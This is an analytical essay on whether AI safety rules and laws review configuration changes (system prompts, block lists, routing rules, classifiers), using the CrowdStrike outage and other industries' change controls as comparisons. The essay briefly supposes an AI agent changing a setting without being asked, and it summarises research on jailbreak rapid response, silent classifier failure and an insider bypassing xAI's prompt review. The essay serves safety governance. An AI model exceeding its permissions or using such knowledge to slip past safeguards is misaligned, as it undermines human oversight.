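The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models carry "systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones. They can use a voluntary Code of Practice to meet these duties. According to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, the European Commission released the Code on 10 July 2025. The safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), is for providers of models with systemic risk "and not AI systems".

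Some changes outside the model itself are still covered. Companies that sign the Code accept that they must keep assessing whether their safeguards work. For each model, they also write a report explaining why its risks are acceptable, and they must update it if they have good reason to think the explanation has been seriously undermined. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* mentions post-training that changes a model's capabilities and new integrations that increase risk as examples. It adds that OpenAI must reconsider the reports on its most capable models at least every six months.

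Switching off the classifier would require an update if the explanation relied on the classifier, which it probably would for a dangerous model. Adding a block-list entry would not require an update. A new prompt or routing rule might, depending on its purpose, and a rule that connected the model to a new service could also count as an integration.

The Commission's guidelines on modified models cover when a company that adapts someone else's model takes on the duties of that model's provider. The test is how much computing power the company uses for the modification, compared with the original training. Editing a prompt, a list or a routing rule involves no training, so a company could change all three without becoming the model's provider. The original provider's duties under the Code do not depend on this test.

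California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, requires developers to publish a report when they release a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. Large developers must explain in their published frameworks how they decide whether a modification is substantial. The phrase refers to the model, so new prompts, block-list entries and routing rules probably do not count. Switching off a separate classifier also does not modify the model in the ordinary sense.

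But SB 53 also requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. A company whose framework promised to keep a classifier running, or to review any decision to remove it, could break the law by quietly switching it off. The legal protection therefore depends partly on how specific the framework is, since a vague promise is easier to keep.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's law. The act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

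### The four changes compared

The table applies to models that are dangerous enough to need special safeguards, where the company's case for release relies on the classifier. "Covered" means the rules require a new review or an updated report, even if the report comes later.

| Rules | New system prompt | Entry added to block list | New routing rule | Classifier switched off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
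| OpenAI | Unclear: may change "deployment conditions" | Not covered: earlier report still applies | Unclear: may change "deployment conditions" | Covered: earlier report "no longer reasonably applicable" |
| Google DeepMind | Not covered: no "meaningful new capabilities" | Not covered: no "meaningful new capabilities" | Not covered: no "meaningful new capabilities" | Unclear: only "updates to a safety case" go to review |
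| Anthropic | Unclear: may not be "noteworthy" | Not covered: "specifics may change" | Unclear: may not be "noteworthy" | Covered, usually afterwards: "track and report" |
| EU Code of Practice | Unclear: depends on the case for accepting the risk | Not covered: the case still holds | Unclear: may be a new integration | Covered: the case no longer holds |
| California's SB 53 | Not covered: model not "substantially modified" | Not covered: model not "substantially modified" | Not covered: model not "substantially modified" | Unclear: depends on the company's own framework |

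Google DeepMind's policy would no longer be clear on whether changing a prompt or routing rule counts as a new model release if the company's safety case relied on that prompt or rule. The safety case might rely, for example, on a prompt that tells the model to refuse dangerous requests.

The added block-list entry is the only change that gets the same answer under every policy and law, and it is the closest counterpart to the file that crashed Windows. CrowdStrike's July update added detection rules, so a reviewer who asked only whether it weakened customers' protection against attackers would have said no. The AI rules have the same limitation. A badly written block-list entry could make a classifier reject thousands of harmless questions or stop the service, but it would not help anyone build a weapon.

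The rules are also limited to very serious harm. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal duties, includes risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident. Grok's antisemitic posts, GPT-4o's flattery and Claude Code's forgetfulness would be very unlikely to meet these thresholds, whether the cause was in the weights or the configuration.

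CrowdStrike's outage cost well over $1 billion. But the four kinds of risk in OpenAI's legal framework are cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control over a model. An AI service crash that halted its customers' businesses would not obviously fit any of them. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic also do other safety work on lesser harms, so a change outside these rules may still get some review.

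### Why the drafters concentrated on models

The companies base their policies on what a model can do. Google DeepMind defines its critical levels as the minimum capabilities a model would need to cause severe harm, and accepts the risk of any model that falls below all its thresholds. A new system prompt cannot give a model knowledge of virology it lacks, so a company that has measured the model's abilities correctly should not need to measure them again after every prompt edit.

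OpenAI designs its tests so that the service customers use, with its ordinary prompt and classifiers, should be no more dangerous than the version tested. It tests a version of the model that almost never refuses, using the most capable settings and the best available scaffolds (software that lets a model use tools and carry out long tasks).

This is a good argument for models that are clearly below the danger level, but it depends on the test finding everything the model can do, and OpenAI acknowledges that it may not. Scaffolds, the software around a model, keep improving, and a later change to them could let the model do things it could not do in the test. OpenAI therefore treats a single test as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". It says it watches for better methods and repeats its evaluations when necessary.

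OpenAI's more thorough evaluations can include laboratory studies and work by outside experts. These are too expensive to repeat for every prompt edit, and a company that had to repeat them would probably stop fixing small problems.

The risk of theft is another reason to assess the model itself. Someone who steals the weights can run them without the company's system prompt, classifiers or routing rules, and may be able to train the model not to refuse requests. A company worried about theft therefore needs to know what the model could do without any safeguards.

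In Europe, the drafters also had to work within the AI Act, which has separate rules for general-purpose models and for AI systems, so they could not have turned the safety chapter into a code for every product built on a model. The independent experts who led work on the chapter described it as a way to comply with "one subset" of the duties for general-purpose models, in a statement reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*.

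### The objection that people use whole systems

People outside the company normally use the model through a service that adds prompts, filters and rules about who may do what. These safeguards make little difference to severe risks while the model lacks dangerous abilities. Once it has such abilities, the company is relying on the safeguards, and a test of the model's abilities no longer shows whether the service is safe.

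Suppose a model refuses 90 percent of requests for help with a weapon, and a classifier stops 95 percent of the dangerous answers that remain. Then 0.5 percent of the requests succeed (0.10 × 0.05 = 0.005). Switching off the classifier would raise that to 10 percent, twenty times as many, without changing the model's score on any test of its capabilities.

Anthropic already maintains special protections because of the risk that its models could help people with basic scientific training make chemical or biological weapons. OpenAI says it has treated models as having crossed a danger threshold when it could not rule out that they had. Anthropic's chief executive wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the safeguards developers choose, and how they test them, determine whether people can misuse AI for a cyberattack or a biological weapon.

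Under the EU Code, companies assessing a model should also consider the software around it. OpenAI goes further for harmful manipulation, such as covert political campaigns, saying that monitoring and other system-level measures after release are often a better defence than testing the model beforehand. This makes sense, because a single misleading post may look harmless until investigators find that the same operator runs hundreds of accounts.

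But the protection then depends on filters and thresholds that staff can change at any time. Under its legal framework, OpenAI already records its reasons for accepting the risks of each covered model, along with foreseeable conditions "under which the justification may no longer hold". If OpenAI listed the loss or weakening of particular safeguards among those conditions, an engineer about to switch one off could check whether the change mattered.

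## How urgent changes can be reviewed, and how far the CrowdStrike comparison holds

An AI company sometimes has little time for even a short check. Once someone posts a working jailbreak, a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards, many others can copy it within the hour. If staff can block it by adding a line to a list, they have a good reason not to wait for a committee. This is the strongest case for exempting configuration changes from review, and it closely resembles CrowdStrike's argument about intruders.

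NIST, the American standards institute, described the same trade-off for software patches in August 2025. Releasing a patch quickly gives attackers less time to exploit a flaw, but testing it thoroughly first makes it less likely to disrupt the organisations that install it.

### What speed buys

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) made the early case for speed. No known defence stopped every jailbreak, and attackers had broken some of the best within hours of release. The paper proposed watching for new jailbreaks and blocking each kind soon after it appeared. The researchers tried this with six kinds of attack on three models that are now old, including GPT-4o. A language model wrote 1,000 variations from one example of each kind, and the researchers used these to build the defences.

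Retraining a safety classifier on these variations worked best, cutting the success rate of the original kinds of attack by a factor of more than 240 and that of altered versions by a factor of more than 15. In a simpler method, a language model wrote regular expressions, the sort of pattern a block list might contain. These also cut the success rate of the original attacks by a factor of more than 15, but lost much more of their effect when attackers altered the prompt. All five methods tested made the models refuse more harmless questions, though the researchers considered the increase acceptable. A block list entry is therefore a useful stopgap until a retrained classifier is ready.

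*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how Sangfor Technologies, a Chinese company, now does this retraining in production. Staff confirm that a new threat is getting past the classifier and supply at least 30 examples. Programs then write about 4,000 training samples, check their format and labels, retrain the classifier and test whether it is good enough to release. Staff step in again only if this fails. An update takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the old manual process. In two months the system handled 14 of 15 new threats without further help, while the manual process had handled three or four a month.

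Releasing such an update to a small group for half an hour first would add only 2 or 3 percent to the time it takes. The same half-hour delay matters much more for a list entry or a prompt edit, which staff can write in minutes.

Automatic tests are fast, but they let some bad updates through. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) reports 100 cases in which a small classifier needed repair. An automatic test accepted 79 of the updates. Detection of harmful requests improved in 44 of these, stayed the same in 27 and fell in 8, by up to about four percentage points. Wrongful blocking rose in 25, always by less than one point. This is a good record for an automatic process, although about one in ten accepted updates weakened the protection they were supposed to repair.

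Peng and colleagues also explained that if a single answer can cause great harm, a company that waits to see an attack before blocking it may be too late. Responding quickly to attacks works better when each failure does little damage, or when an attacker needs a long series of exchanges. The researchers wanted companies to have efficient pipelines for testing and releasing updates, which is an argument for faster tests rather than for skipping them.

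### How other fields control data that steers software

Standards in aviation, industrial safety, government computing and medicine all cover changes of this kind, and none exempts a file just because it contains data instead of code.

**Aviation.** Authorities use the DO-178C standard to certify aircraft software. Its term for configuration is "parameter data items". *PDI's*, a page by the aviation training company AFuzion, defines these as configurable elements outside the program that alter its behaviour. They let a manufacturer reuse a certified program with less recertification, but the manufacturer has to verify the data almost as rigorously as the code.

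A paper by the Forum for Aeronautical Software (2022), a user group for the standard, explains the two main objectives, 8 and 9. Under objective 8, the file must have the structure that the requirements define and contain nothing else, and every value must be correct and consistent with the others. Under objective 9, the manufacturer needs evidence that verification covered every element of the file. The Forum compares this to the evidence that tests have exercised all of a program's code. Objective 8 applies to four levels of software, and objective 9 to the three most critical of those. At the top two levels, someone independent has to do the work.

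CrowdStrike's July file would have passed the structural part of objective 8, because it had the 21 fields that its definition called for. Objective 9 would have been a better safeguard, because the company would have had to show that it had checked the pattern in field 21. The obvious way to do so was to run the rule on a sensor, and the sensor would have crashed. But manufacturers choose how to demonstrate coverage, and a purely written check could have missed the fault.

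Gathering evidence for every element is expensive, and aircraft makers do not release new data 11 times a day. But they sometimes fill in a file during manufacture or maintenance, after certification. Another paper by the Forum for Aeronautical Software raises the question of how to show at certification that such a file will be correct. Microsoft faced the same difficulty when it certified the Falcon sensor.

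The industrial safety standard IEC 61508 covers electronic safety systems such as the laser scanners that protect workers near machines. A blog post by the chip maker Analog Devices explains that under the standard, configuration data counts as safety-related if it influences the safety function. Engineers then have to specify the data, enter it through a controlled process, verify and validate it, and protect it from unauthorised changes.

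This rule depends on what the data does, so CrowdStrike could not have avoided it by pointing out that a channel file was not code. Here too, checking the data takes nearly as much work as checking code, although engineers can adapt the process. The IEC classes the annex on adapting it to data-driven systems as informative, meaning it is guidance rather than a requirement.

NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* is a catalogue that American federal agencies use and many companies adopt voluntarily. Control CM-3 requires an organisation to decide which types of change it will control. It must review each proposed change of those types for its effect on security and privacy, record the decision, keep the records and monitor the process. An organisation can still exempt a type of change, but it must decide to do so and document that decision.

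NIST makes the control stricter for more important systems. CSF Tools' *CM-3* shows that organisations must test changes beforehand on systems where a failure would have a moderate or high impact. Only high-impact systems need an automatic mechanism that blocks a change until someone approves it.

NIST's *Guide for Security-Focused Configuration Management of Information Systems* (2021) comes closest of these documents to a design for a fast track. It lets an organisation approve some types of change in advance. In an emergency, staff can make a change without the usual process, but they still have to control it, and a review board examines it as soon as practical afterwards. At least one authorised person other than the requester has to vet each change that is not exempt. The guide also puts testing tools under configuration control, a precaution that McAfee lacked when an engineer altered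 its test machines in 2010. The main drawback is the staff time required, especially if an organisation uses the guide's option of requiring a board of at least three people for a high-impact system.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets manufacturers of AI-enabled devices submit a predetermined change control plan along with the device. According to FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the plan should set out the planned changes, the method for developing, validating and implementing them, and an assessment of their impact. Once the agency has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission each time. The plan can cover changes that software makes automatically as well as those that people make.

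Much of the work comes at the start, because the manufacturer has to foresee the changes and design the tests before it knows exactly what it will need. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) notes that some modifications still require a new submission.

An AI company could write a similar plan for its safety classifier. The company cannot predict the next jailbreak, but it knows it will need new list entries and can decide in advance what tests they must pass. Its own safety committee lacks the FDA's outside authority, so the company would be approving its own plan unless a regulator took on that role.

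Under the American rules for these plans, a manufacturer that compares a new device with an older one must use the older device as it was before any changes under the plan, the FDA explains. The same precaution would help AI companies, which have a similar problem with gradual decline. If a test tolerates a loss of one percentage point in detection, ten updates in a row could each lose one point and pass. Comparing each update with the last fully reviewed version would reveal the total loss of ten points.

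### One urgent block-list entry, released in three ways

Suppose 1,000 people start using a chatbot each minute, each asking one question. (The figures are invented.) Someone discovers a jailbreak, and attackers use it successfully twice a minute. An employee writes a block-list entry that stops it, but the entry may also block harmless questions.

The company can release the entry in three ways:

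- **Full review** takes two days and finds any mistake before release.
- **An exemption** lets the employee release the entry to everyone at once.
- **A fast track** starts with ten minutes of automatic tests and five minutes for a second person to approve the entry. The company applies it to 1 percent of traffic for 30 minutes and then to everyone. The entry expires a day after its first release unless a full review has approved it.

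The last two columns show how many people would use the chatbot while a bad entry was active for them, if the fast track's tests and second approver both missed the mistake.

| Route | Delay before everyone is protected | Successful attacks during the delay | Users exposed if staff notice after 20 minutes | Users exposed if nobody notices for two days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full review | 2 days | 5,760 | None | None |
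| Exemption | None | None | 20,000 | 2.88 million |
| Fast track | 45 minutes | About 90 | 200 | 1.41 million |

The fast track exposes 99 percent fewer people than the exemption if staff notice the mistake quickly. Otherwise, starting with a small group makes almost no difference, and most of the benefit comes from the expiry date.

The size of the mistake also matters. Over 30 minutes, the 1 percent group contains 300 people. An entry that wrongly blocks 5 percent of questions would affect about 15 of them, which monitoring should detect. An entry that wrongly blocks only one question in 500 has a 55 percent chance of affecting nobody in the group (0.998³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.55). Automatic tests are better at finding such a narrow mistake, because running the entry on 100,000 harmless questions would block about 200 of them.

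The fast track is not always better than an exemption. Suppose one entry in 100 is bad and staff notice it after 20 minutes. The fast track then spares an average of 198 people per entry from exposure to a bad entry. If a bad entry blocks 5 percent of questions, only about ten of those people would have received a wrongful refusal. But the fast track also allows about 90 more attacks. The company can easily accept these if the jailbreak makes the chatbot swear, but if it produces instructions for a weapon, they are much worse than ten wrongful refusals.

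A company could therefore shorten the wait for the most dangerous jailbreaks by skipping the 30-minute stage. The tests and the second approver would still take 15 minutes, during which about 30 attacks would succeed. The company could also send suspicious requests to a more restricted model until the entry is ready. But it should be reluctant to drop the tests, because a bad entry can cause an outage as well as block a few legitimate questions. The firewall rule that took down Cloudflare in 2019 was also a pattern for recognising attacks.

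The fast track should cover only changes that add protection, because staff seldom need to remove an entry, raise a threshold or switch off a classifier within the hour. The main exception is when a recent change has caused a fault, in which case they can restore the last approved version without writing anything new.

With automatic expiry, a good entry disappears if the reviewers are late, and the jailbreak works again. The system should warn them well before the deadline. For a dangerous jailbreak, the company might prefer to keep the entry past the deadline and alert a manager. Either choice is safer than leaving an emergency change in place because everyone has forgotten it.

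### Where the comparison with CrowdStrike holds

AI companies can make the same kind of change as CrowdStrike did in July 2024. A few lines of data can alter a service for everyone at once, and the company's rules may require less review of them because they do not change the model. At xAI, old instructions reached the @grok bot through an update to other code. Under Google DeepMind's published policy, a new system prompt does not lead to a new assessment of dangerous capabilities.

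The comparison describes AI companies' practices less well. CrowdStrike admitted that its content updates skipped the staged release it used for code. Anthropic, however, tested the length limits in Claude Code's prompt for several weeks, and xAI, by its own account, had a review process for prompts. Their failures happened because the checks were too narrow or too easy to avoid, not because prompts were exempt. The companies have published too little about their classifier lists and thresholds for outsiders to know whether those are exempt.

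Another difference is that worse answers are less obvious than a crash. Anthropic took a month to correct its routing error of August 2025. A weakened safety classifier can be even harder to notice, because the people who get past it have no reason to complain. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026) examines classifiers that judge a text by its embedding, a list of numbers that another model produces to represent the text. A very small update to this embedding model can silently break the classifier. The paper advises companies to retrain the classifier after every such update, and not to rely on its confidence scores alone to detect a failure. Reviewing only changes to the classifier would miss the problem, because the classifier itself has not changed.

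*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), which describes safeguards against jailbreaks, reports that bugs in the infrastructure around a classifier could also act as jailbreaks. Even a perfect classifier is useless if a configuration error stops it from working. The paper therefore recommends testing the complete service and having people regularly attack it, because automatic tests can cover too few cases.

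AI companies can undo a faulty change much more easily than CrowdStrike could. They run most of their models on their own servers, so they can restore an old prompt for everyone without touching a customer's computer. CrowdStrike withdrew its file quickly, but technicians then spent days repairing machines. An AI company can therefore reduce the damage most by noticing faults sooner, whereas CrowdStrike had more to gain from preventing them. For a change that can only make answers a little longer or duller, good monitoring and a quick rollback may be enough.

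But restoring the old prompt does not undo what the model has already done. Others may have copied an antisemitic post or instructions for making a weapon, and an AI agent may have deleted files or added faulty code to a customer's program. If customers run a model on their own machines, the company also loses much of its advantage over CrowdStrike. Changes that could cause lasting harm need a check before release, however easy they are to reverse.

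### Accident and intent

There is no sign that anyone at CrowdStrike meant to cause a crash. At xAI, someone deliberately changed Grok's prompt in May 2025 and, according to the company, got around its review process. Controls designed for honest mistakes can be much less effective against an employee like that, who may know which tests a change must pass and how to avoid attracting attention.

| Control | Mainly addresses | Reason |
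|---|---|---|
| Automatic tests | Accident | An insider who knows the tests can write a change that passes |
| Release to a small group first | Accident | A malicious change can stay inactive until a chosen date or phrase |
| Bounds checks and safe defaults | Accident | They stop invalid data, but a harmful instruction can be valid |
| Limits on who can make changes | Intent | They keep most employees from acting alone, though they also prevent some slips |
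| A second approver | Both | A colleague may spot a mistake, and an insider needs to deceive or recruit that colleague |
| Searches for unapproved changes | Both | They can reveal a forgotten edit or a deliberate bypass |
| Records that employees cannot alter | Both | They help engineers find a fault and investigators find the person responsible |
| Automatic expiry | Both | It limits how long an unreviewed change can last |

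The labels show each control's main strength. Releasing changes to a small group first, for example, can also limit the harm from a malicious change whose effects appear at once. In its catalogue, NIST also advises organisations to test changes in a separate environment and look for "intentional malice" as well as flaws.

Under what NIST calls dual authorisation, two qualified people have to approve and implement a change. Rotating the duty among staff makes it harder for two of them to conspire. Waiting for a second person is a risk when public safety requires an immediate response, according to a related control reproduced in G5 Cyber Security's *NIST SP 800-53*. A company that wants both speed and dual authorisation has to keep two people on call even at hours like about 3:15 in the morning, when the May edit to Grok took effect.

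According to NIST's guide, people can work outside the process unless the system itself restricts changes. Yet NIST requires an automatic block on unapproved changes only for high-impact systems, and its control for finding unauthorised changes is in none of its standard sets. An organisation could therefore follow the set for moderate-impact systems and have neither of the controls most relevant to the May incident. The automatic block would also apply to an AI agent that changed a setting without being asked, provided the agent could not approve its own work or use someone else's credentials.

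### If people have to approve everything

Requiring a person to review every change can make the reviews worse. CrowdStrike released about 4,000 content updates a year. If one in 40,000 could cause a mass crash, which is roughly the rate in its record, a reviewer would on average approve ten years of good updates before seeing a bad one, and few people would still be reading carefully by then. Spending five minutes on each update would take 55 minutes a day, which would be manageable for CrowdStrike. But Cloudflare produced 288 feature files a day, and reviewing them at the same pace would have taken 24 hours.

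Routine approval also gives false reassurance. An employee who knows a colleague will check the entry may write it less carefully, and the colleague may assume that the author and the tests have already found any problems. The company then has two signatures on an entry that may not have been properly reviewed.

This is a strong objection to giving every change the same human review, but it does not justify an exemption from all checks. Programs can test every change without becoming less thorough through repetition. Human reviewers can then focus on changes that fail a test, could do serious harm or differ from anything the company has released before. Sangfor's system uses people this way, to confirm each new threat and handle the cases that the programs cannot solve.

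A program could also have detected that several of the changes that caused outages did something for the first time. CrowdStrike's July rule was the first to put a specific pattern in field 21. In June 2025 Google added the first policy to use its new quota check, and in December 2025 Cloudflare used its killswitch for the first time on a rule with the action "execute". If the release systems had flagged first uses, staff could have tested these few changes more thoroughly while letting routine ones through quickly.

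The method works less well for prompts, because almost every edit contains a sentence the model has not received before. The company can instead run the old and new prompts on the same set of questions and show the reviewer the answers that changed most. If the set had included hateful threads, this comparison would have given a reviewer a much better chance of stopping Grok's July instructions than reading the instructions did.
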